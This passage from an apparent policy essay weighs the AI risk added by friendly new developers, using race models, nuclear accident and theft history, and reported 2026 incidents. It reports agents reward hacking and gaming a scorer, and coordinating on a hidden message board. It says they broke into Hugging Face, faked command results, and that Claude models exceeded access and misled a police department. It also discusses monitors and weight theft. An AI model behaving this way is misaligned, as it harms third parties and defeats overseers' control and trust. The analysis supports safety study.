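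Models from different developers probably do not make errors independently, since developers train similar networks on similar data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models tended to miss the same questions in the same direction, and the correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found shared mistakes across developers, with more overlap among larger models and among models from the same company. According to *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten forecasting agents built on different models are equivalent to only about 2.2 independent forecasters, because their errors have a correlation of about 0.4.

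Suppose that ten entrants' failures also had a correlation of 0.4. This would happen, for example, if all ten shared the same luck in four years out of ten and had separate luck in the other six. The yearly chance of at least one failure would then drop from 18.3 to 11.8 percent. Each entrant would still have a 2 percent chance of failing, so the average number of failures would stay the same, but they would be clustered in fewer years. If one particular entrant failed, there would be at least a 40 percent chance that all the others failed in the same year, when nobody would be able to help.

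Forecasting errors are a rough proxy for losses of control. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that whether models agree too much depends on how one expects independent models to behave. For example, unrelated models will miss the same questions if those questions are hard. The reason for the overlap hardly matters for the risk from several entrants. If models above a certain level of capability are hard for anyone to contain, entrants will fail together even if they share no code.

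A new developer behind the frontier may add no risk. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a technology that will cause a disaster if it crosses an unknown threshold. Only the leader can cross it first, so a rival close behind adds no direct danger. On this view, if last year's American model was harmless, a Korean or French model that matches it is harmless too.

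That approach is reasonable for a danger that comes from the technology itself, but it works less well for dangers that depend on safeguards. A follower can lose control of a model that the leader kept contained, or lose the weights to a thief who could not get into the leader's data centre. So p is probably lower for followers than for the leader, but it isn't zero.

### Well-meaning actors who disagree

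The failures discussed so far are something like accidents. But a developer may also do something dangerous because it believes the danger is small. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that the number of actors matters here too, even if they all want only the common good.

In the model, each of N actors can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Nobody knows the step's true value, V. Each actor estimates V with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If V is negative and each actor has a chance p of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same expression as for entrants.

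Suppose the step's true value, V, is −1, which makes it clearly a bad idea, and the actors' errors in estimating V follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor goes ahead 16 percent of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent, and with five it is 58 percent. No actor is biased, but the most optimistic one decides for the whole group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

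Bostrom and colleagues give a nuclear example. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than the information would. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the magazine was wrong.

The unilateralist's curse applies to friendly owners too, because the model behind it assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it. An actor's good intentions are therefore no evidence that its judgement is right. Each friendly developer that Washington accepts is one more government or firm that can decide alone that an AI model is safe to train or release. Rendall and colleagues, who apply the curse to AI, argue that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about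 what is safe, so the least cautious one may determine the outcome.

Actors who know about the curse can correct for it by demanding more evidence. In one version of the model, where V also follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, two actors should each go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. Actors can also pool their information, take a majority vote or defer to an existing institution. Deferring to national law doesn't help much when the actors are states, because the state that rates the step most favourably is the most likely to allow it. In 1974, American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA until they agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference the following February.

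In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks institutions often limit the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch them. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies, and he names future AI as a case of all three.

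The model also leaves out factors that could weaken or strengthen the curse. Developers watch one another's results, so their errors are not independent, and they have commercial reasons to go ahead. If the step is a good one, extra actors only make it more likely that someone takes it. The curse also works in reverse when any one of several actors can block a step. If the US, China and the EU could each veto a new developer, the most pessimistic of the three would decide, and some worthwhile entrants would never start.

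### Enmity and the number of teams

Friendly developers still compete, and competition can lead them to take risks that none would take alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

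A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all teams choose the same safety level S. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e·S to it, so it gains ε·e·S/μ. But it would have won anyway with a probability of 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when S = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore

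1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least as large as en.

The equation always multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so doubling the teams cancels out halving the enmity. With μ at 1, two teams with maximum enmity have a 50 percent chance of disaster. Halving their enmity removes the risk, and adding two more teams with the same reduced enmity brings it back to 50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs", but by the same equation, enough friendly teams can be as dangerous as a few hostile ones.

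More information makes the race more dangerous in this model. For the two bitter rivals, the risk is 50 percent when neither knows any capabilities and 67 percent when each knows its own or both know each other's as well. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they reduce it when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk falls from 2.1 percent for two teams to 0.5 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

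The model assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams, so it cannot represent a friendly newcomer that enters a race between two hostile powers. Each team also chooses its level of safety only once and cannot observe the others and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), lets two firms speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the two firms can hold each other to a safe pace even though both are selfish. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Seeing each other's progress helps the firms cooperate in this model, because a firm that can hide its capabilities for a while has more to gain from abandoning the safe pace.

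*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows that extra competitors can raise the risk of catastrophe even when none of them are enemies. The labs in its model are ordinary commercial rivals in one country, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them stand to gain. Each lab keeps the whole advantage of arriving early but counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. In an illustrative calculation, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. With three labs following a common rule on pace, it is 6 percent.

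Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the strength of the competition to match that example's pace, so those percentages are not forecasts. The increase with the number of labs is more informative. He kept the total danger at any given pace the same as he added labs, so all of the increase comes from labs going faster. When he instead gave each lab a fixed danger of its own, some labs slowed down as others joined, but the total risk still rose in every case he calculated, up to five labs.

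Gan assumes that the labs' safety effort is fixed and that they start level, whereas friendly entrants such as France and South Korea would start from behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people in a two-player race where they chose between safe and unsafe development. The experiment varied how large the risk could become, but it was falling behind that pushed players towards the unsafe option. The risk fell only on the player who took it, and players in a laboratory may not behave as governments would. Still, if the result carries over, a well-meaning entrant trying to catch up will be under more pressure than the leader to cut corners on safety.

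## Can a well-meaning owner lose control?

Governments that meant no harm have lost control of nuclear weapons more than once, so the contrast with AI is less sharp than premise 2 suggests. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched the history of the American nuclear force for close calls to test two theories about how organisations handle dangerous technology. According to high-reliability theory, good design, backup systems and constant training can make serious accidents extremely rare. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his theory of normal accidents that they are bound to happen eventually in any system whose parts interact unpredictably and where one failure quickly sets off the next. Sagan found so many near misses that he sided mostly with Perrow, even though the American arsenal had looked like a good case for high reliability because it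 had never had an accidental nuclear explosion.

One false alarm happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong bell, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors, thinking that a war had started. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

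The alarm was a safety measure, and everyone involved was trying to protect the country. Sagan attributes such events mostly to how organizations work rather than to anyone's intentions. Backup systems add complexity, units hide their mistakes to avoid blame, and commanders take a run of good luck as proof that the system works. These problems can arise as easily in a friendly state's armed forces as in a hostile one's.

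The US Defense Department has acknowledged 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons that happened between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion. In crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, the conventional explosives in American hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium on the territory of friendly states.

The Goldsboro accident probably came closest to a nuclear explosion. On the night of 23 January 1961, a B-52 bomber leaked fuel and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two hydrogen bombs fell out, each about 250 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The breakup pulled the safing pins from one of them, much as a deliberate release would have, so its timer ran and its parachute opened. It landed almost undamaged. A switch that the crew had to set from the cockpit was still at "safe".

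Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at the Sandia weapons laboratory, reviewed the accident in 1969. He concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe, and thought a short circuit could plausibly have bypassed it as the plane broke up. The recovery team found the other bomb buried in a muddy field with its switch at "armed", though the rest of its arming sequence was incomplete.

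A more recent accident involved India, which Washington had accepted as a responsible state. On 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake during maintenance. The missile, which carried no warhead, came down about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan and hurt nobody. India took two days to admit the mistake publicly, and it later dismissed three officers for not following procedure. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons, had only a few minutes to work out what was coming, and it chose not to retaliate. American officials had praised India for refusing to pass on nuclear technology, not for the work of its maintenance crews.

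### What a lock on a warhead has to withstand

In 1962 the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. President Kennedy ordered them first for weapons in Europe, where allied troops worked close to American warheads. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. The links guard against unauthorized people, while designers rely on other parts to protect against crashes and fires. They surround the firing circuit with a barrier that opens only for a very specific signal, and they make an essential component so fragile that heat destroys it before the barrier fails.

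Some friendly owners have controlled their nuclear weapons less strictly than others. The BBC reported in 2007 that until Britain retired its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998, the Royal Air Force armed them with a key like one for a bicycle lock. Britain's missile submarines could also fire without a code from shore. The United States trusted Britain more than any other nuclear state, but that trust had little to do with how Britain secured its weapons.

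Even so, a warhead's failures are limited in two ways. It explodes at most once, with a yield its designers know roughly in advance. It is also passive, meaning that nothing inside it tries to defeat its locks, so engineers can list the conditions a lock must survive, such as heat, impact and stray current, and test it against each. The switch at Goldsboro, for example, had to survive a violent accident.

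An accident could still do far more damage than the explosion itself if a government mistook it for an attack. The Volk Field incident and the BrahMos launch both carried this risk, which is the main reason not to treat nuclear accidents as small. But people would have to act for an accident to become a war, and so far someone has always stopped before that happened.

### How training can produce the wrong aim

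Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for high scores. The score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, and a model that earns a high score in a way the developer didn't intend is reward hacking.

A simplified model shows how cheating can spread. Let w be the chance that honest work earns the reward, and k the chance that cheating does. If each round of training makes every behaviour more common in proportion to the reward it earned, each round multiplies the odds of cheating by

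k / w.

If w is 0.3 and k is 0.9, the odds triple each round, and a habit that starts in 1 percent of attempts appears in 71 percent after five rounds. Real training takes much smaller steps, but in the same direction.

If graders detect cheating with probability d and give it no reward, the multiplier becomes k(1 − d)/w, so cheating declines only if d is above 1 − w/k, or two-thirds in this example. Some tasks are impossible, however, because a file is missing or the software is broken. On these tasks w is zero, and the only attempts that earn a reward are cheats that the graders missed. Stricter grading then has the side effect of rewarding only the best-hidden cheats.

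OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found both patterns in its own training records. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent, a copy of a model that works through a task by itself by running commands on a computer. The agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's longer technical report describes another agent that had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, although the page offered no way to do so. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and also earned a reward. Probing of this kind became more common as the training run went on.

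A model that learns to cheat on some tasks may also misbehave beyond them. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study in which researchers gave an experimental model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to do so. The study shows that cheating can lead to worse behaviour, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers set up the conditions deliberately.

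A system that makes plans can treat a safeguard as an obstacle to a higher score. If one route is closed, it can look for another, and if it can communicate with other copies of itself, it can use what they have learned. Rendall and colleagues extend this reasoning to AI far more intelligent than people. A country that won a race to build such a system might lose control of it, and the system could end up dominating its owner along with everyone else. No existing model is close to that, but in the summer of 2026 a much weaker system got out of its owner's control for several days.

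### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not asked them to, and it did not know at the time what they were doing (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to find and use a weakness in a practice program and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it ran the test without many of the safeguards its customers' models have. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

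The trouble had begun during training in May. Agents that could not finish their tasks started leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI had set up the service partly to reduce their direct contact with the internet. What followed resembles what Sagan described. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed the notes and some forbidden internet use. On 27 June, a security alert led other staff to the agents' improvised message board, but the responders on call advised that the test need not stop. The service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs that also wiped the board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, although the leaders handling the crash did not yet understand what the messages meant. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

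The best outside account comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 found the message board and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, according to OpenAI, and downloaded four private collections of code. Other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

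Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI detected unusual activity on its own network three days later, and on 20 July its investigators linked that activity to the break-in.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Many of them had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, but those made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents worked out within four hours how to produce the hidden text for any task without solving it. But they inferred from a published paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text, so they looked for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer. OpenAI had never built that check, so the answers the agents already had would have passed without the attack.

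The agents shared work as well as tips. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and others passed on parts of their assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The agents also influenced one another's aims. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused, but it continued after another agent posted "GO", which it took as permission. Some agents refused to take part. One described the activity as "clearly unethical", and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

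About 7 percent of the agent records that Wijk and colleagues collected contained faked command results. These were small, easily noticed tests of a technique for misleading the scorer, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and the agreed scope covered only the period up to 13 July. Because there was so much material, they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact their report, though they say it removed nothing important beyond what they note in the text.

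Whether the episode counts as a loss of control depends on the word "promptly" in the definition. The agents acted against OpenAI's wishes, but nothing suggests that they could have resisted a shutdown. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, once it saw what was happening, but that was eight days after the first breach of Hugging Face's servers. An owner can't promptly stop something it hasn't noticed, so this was a loss of control, though a much milder one than if the agents had kept running after OpenAI tried to turn them off.

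### Smaller incidents at Anthropic and in a government test

Anthropic has had similar failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of the cases, but it missed a batch of records that included the fourth, from January. It then searched about 481 million records, reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious and found nothing else as serious.

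The British government's AI Security Institute, whose job is to test models for dangers like these, had a similar experience. In its cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time but has since changed.

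Claude also did things on real websites that its users had not intended, both in tests and in Anthropic's everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists four kinds of behaviour: Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required payment or permission, and got around limits on its own web access. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and had seen someone who matched the description, though it had no such information.

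Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact and considered them much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Were the incidents minor?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think it matters little. Nobody was hurt. In the cybersecurity tests, the developers had asked the models to hack something, removed some of their safeguards and, by design or by mistake, left them a way to reach the internet. The agents at OpenAI were trying to get a passing grade, which is very different from seeking power. OpenAI calls the break-in an outlier that needed several unusual conditions at once, namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other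 agents.

The sceptic can also point to the repairs. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers' models use, the tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold in preliminary experiments. Its current monitoring system, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all tool-using training and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has also begun to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. In the simple model above, that raises w from zero, which makes it a better remedy than detection alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar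 monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test before they happen. Anthropic also checked recent evaluations run with its own containment tools and found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar but broader argument. They expect people to keep AI under control with familiar methods such as auditing, monitoring and giving each system only the access it needs. The 2026 incidents partly support this view, since ordinary security measures would have prevented most of the harm.

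But OpenAI already had many of those measures and had not switched them on for these tests. It had monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations where the break-in happened. Sagan describes this sort of gap, and good intentions did not close it. The figures for how well the monitors would have worked also benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors during the investigation to recognise this type of behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that the next failure may look different.

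OpenAI disagrees with the sceptics. It calls the episode a "warning shot" and accepts that its models' present abilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, went further and called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The worry is that more capable agents would be harder to catch. Investigators could reconstruct so much of what these agents did because the agents described their plans openly in their written reasoning, and there is no guarantee that later models' reasoning will be as easy to read.

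Another reason the damage has stayed small may be that the models' capabilities are limited. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably could not do much harm in secret even if they tried. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives the reviewers' best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly brief and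 relied on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed it, though the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions.

The sceptics are right about the harm so far, but limited capability is a poor safeguard when developers are working to remove the limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a related danger, that AI will accelerate AI research beyond what people can manage. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

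### Would friendly newcomers take more care?

The companies in these incidents are American and publish more about safety than most of their competitors. They still had these failures, so friendly newcomers would need to be unusually careful to do better.

The available ratings give little sign that developers from friendly countries are safer. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, graded nine developers on 37 indicators of safety practice. Anthropic came top with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+, according to *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). France's Mistral got an F, as did the American company xAI and China's DeepSeek. If friendliness to the United States were a good guide to safety, we would expect Mistral to have scored much closer to Anthropic than to DeepSeek.

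The grades need to be interpreted with some care. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that it judged the whole industry to be failing against "existential" threats. Its index also gives weight to what companies publish, which favours large firms with policy staff. A developer with weaker models has fewer dangers to write about. The grades also do not predict incidents in any simple way, since Anthropic had the highest grade and still had to report several.

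Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, uses that last point against his competitors. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) describes an interview in which he called the American debate about AI safety a cover for his rivals' negligence and said that Mistral would not slow down. The known break-ins did happen at his rivals, but OpenAI learned of its own only after the damage was done, and Anthropic found one of its four only on a second search, seven months late. A company that reports no incidents may have had none or may not have looked as hard, and Mensch's remarks don't help outsiders tell which.

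Mistral also publishes the weights of its strongest model. According to Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a tracker of AI safety risks found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Once weights are public, anyone can run the model without the monitors that OpenAI now relies on, so how the model behaves unmonitored matters more.

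Written commitments are a little more encouraging. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral and the South Korean firms Naver and Samsung were among 16 companies that promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Naver published its framework within weeks and named loss of control as one of its main concerns. Mistral had not published one by the February 2025 deadline.

The law may make up for some of this. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training Mistral Large 4 took five and a half million chip-hours. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, which is only a plausible guess, the total was about 2 × 10²⁵, twice the threshold. South Korea has a government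 institute for AI safety and, since January 2026, an AI law with safety duties for the largest models. This is reason to expect more care from both countries than the grades alone suggest, if regulators enforce the rules against companies their governments regard as national champions.

Money may be a bigger problem than attitude. South Korea has allotted all the state money for its frontier program to chips and training data, so money for safety work will have to come from the companies' share or from other budgets. Safety work is expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to study records of about 1,300 agents from a few days of one incident. Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of records to be reasonably sure it had found its worst cases. A smaller developer will run fewer agents and have fewer records to search, but also fewer people who know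 what to look for. As a follower, it will also face the pressure to catch up that made players in the race experiment choose the unsafe option.

Newcomers do have some advantages. They can read what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their mistakes and copy the fixes before making the same ones. Their models are also weaker, which protects them for now, just as METR thinks limited capability protects Anthropic. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that Large 4 is the best model from outside the United States and China, but that it scores below open models from four Chinese companies on a general index. But its best result was in a cybersecurity test, which measures the kind of skill that the agents used against Hugging Face.

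That protection may not last long. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to be about as capable as its July agents soon. Before South Korea's program has a model that capable, its engineers will need to decide which tests to monitor, who may stop a run and what an agent should do when its task is impossible. OpenAI settled most of those questions only after the break-in.

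## Can a friendly owner keep its program from being stolen?

A developer can keep perfect control of its own systems and still have a copy stolen. Friendly states have lost nuclear secrets to theft more than once, and the most damaging thief was probably Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for URENCO, the company through which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands enriched uranium for power stations. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily. Most reactors use uranium with up to about 5 percent uranium-235, while bombs usually use about 90 percent. URENCO's centrifuges, fast-spinning metal tubes that separate the isotopes in uranium gas, could enrich uranium to either level.

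Khan first visited URENCO's Dutch plant at Almelo within a week of starting work. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that he had no clearance for the plant but went there often with his employers' consent. The centrifuge building had a snack shop, and workers without full clearance routinely wandered through, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*. In late 1974, URENCO's Dutch partner had Khan translate the designs of two advanced German centrifuges into Dutch, which left him alone with the documents for 16 days. He had already written to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. In December 1975, he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers.

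Dutch intelligence had been watching Khan almost from the start. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economy minister and later prime minister, said the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that it could follow him and learn more. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons. The government's own inquiry could not establish beyond doubt that he had deliberately taken secrets. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* accuses the government of playing the affair down, which even a friendly government has reason to do when it is embarrassed.

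The Soviet Union stole secrets from the American atomic bomb project through spies at the Los Alamos laboratory. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came there with the British team, and the Americans relied on Britain's vetting of him. In 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently passed on similar information. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, closely copied the one that destroyed Nagasaki.

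### What Washington tolerated in Pakistan

The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 after learning of Khan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a supply route to the Afghan resistance. It agreed to give Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over six years. Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option* describes the American hope that a security relationship would eventually persuade Pakistan to do without the bomb.

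*The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) collects declassified papers that show how that hope worked out. In July 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani who was trying to smuggle out krytrons, high-speed switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. After a plea bargain he was simply deported, and an official at the American arms control agency later conceded that the State Department may have been reluctant to push too hard. In August, officials described a "stark choice" between accepting Pakistan's nuclear activities and ending the security relationship, and thought either would be a serious defeat. In September President Reagan wrote to Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, welcoming his assurance that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 percent. Reagan did not explicitly threaten to cut off aid, and Zia did not mention the limit in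 his reply.

Another smuggling arrest followed in 1987, and the White House used loopholes in American law to avoid imposing sanctions, according to Pakistan Today (2013). Washington finally stopped aid in 1990, soon after the Soviet army left Afghanistan.

By then Khan was selling what he had taken. Laufer reports that in the mid-1980s he began ordering twice as many centrifuge parts as Pakistan needed, and Western intelligence apparently missed the change. Iran received more than 2,000 components by 1995. From 1997 Libya bought 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more, then ordered parts for 10,000 of a better model. It also got blueprints for a nuclear weapon, apparently Chinese in origin. Khan reportedly made over $100 million from Libya alone. His dealings with North Korea are the least certain, but he went there at least 13 times and may have traded enrichment equipment for missile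 technology. He confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president soon pardoned him.

Whether these sales count as theft from Pakistan depends on what its government knew. The government says Khan acted alone. If so, Pakistan lost its technology to an insider much as the Netherlands had, and its rulers' good intentions would have made no difference. But military officers travelled with Khan to North Korea, and he claimed that the head of the army knew about the exchange, which the army chief denied. If the government approved it, the owner's intentions did matter, and the North Korean case is evidence about whether an owner can be trusted rather than whether it can prevent theft. The Dutch case is clearer because nobody suggests the Netherlands wanted Pakistan to have the bomb.

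### What a thief still has to do

Khan's blueprints saved Pakistan years of research, but it still had to produce the material for a bomb. His laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978, more than two years after he left the Netherlands. In an August 1984 memorandum, the CIA estimated that Pakistan was still at least two years from having significant quantities of bomb material. Laufer dates the first bomb's worth to the mid-1980s, so the effort took about a decade, even with government funding and parts from European companies. The Soviet Union, which had a huge program of its own, needed four years after Fuchs's report to build a bomb.

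Libya never built a nuclear weapon. Each centrifuge of the type it ordered has about 100 parts, so 10,000 centrifuges require about a million parts, which somebody has to make and ship. In October 2003 the authorities intercepted the German cargo ship BBC China on its way to Libya with components for 1,000 centrifuges. Libya gave up its weapons program two months later. It had possessed a bomb design for about two years but couldn't use it without the fuel.

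A thief doesn't need a factory to use stolen weights, only computers and the model's architecture, which is how its calculations are arranged. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, equal to about 750 words). GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the same sum would pay for the model to process about 12 trillion words.

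The leading American companies do not publish the size of their models, but Mistral Large 4, at about a terabyte, gives a reasonable idea of the scale. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 2.3 terabytes, enough for the weights and the model's working memory. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which many criminal groups and every state can afford.

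File size does give the defender some help. The time needed to copy a file over a network is

time = size in bits / speed of the connection.

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it at one gigabit a second takes a little over two hours. A thief could instead spread the copy over 16 days, as long as Khan had with the German designs, at only 5.8 megabits a second, about the rate of a streamed high-definition film. But if the owner's network blocked any unexplained outgoing traffic above 0.1 megabits a second, the copy would take two and a half years. Anthropic uses limits of this kind, though they don't stop someone from carrying the data out on a drive.

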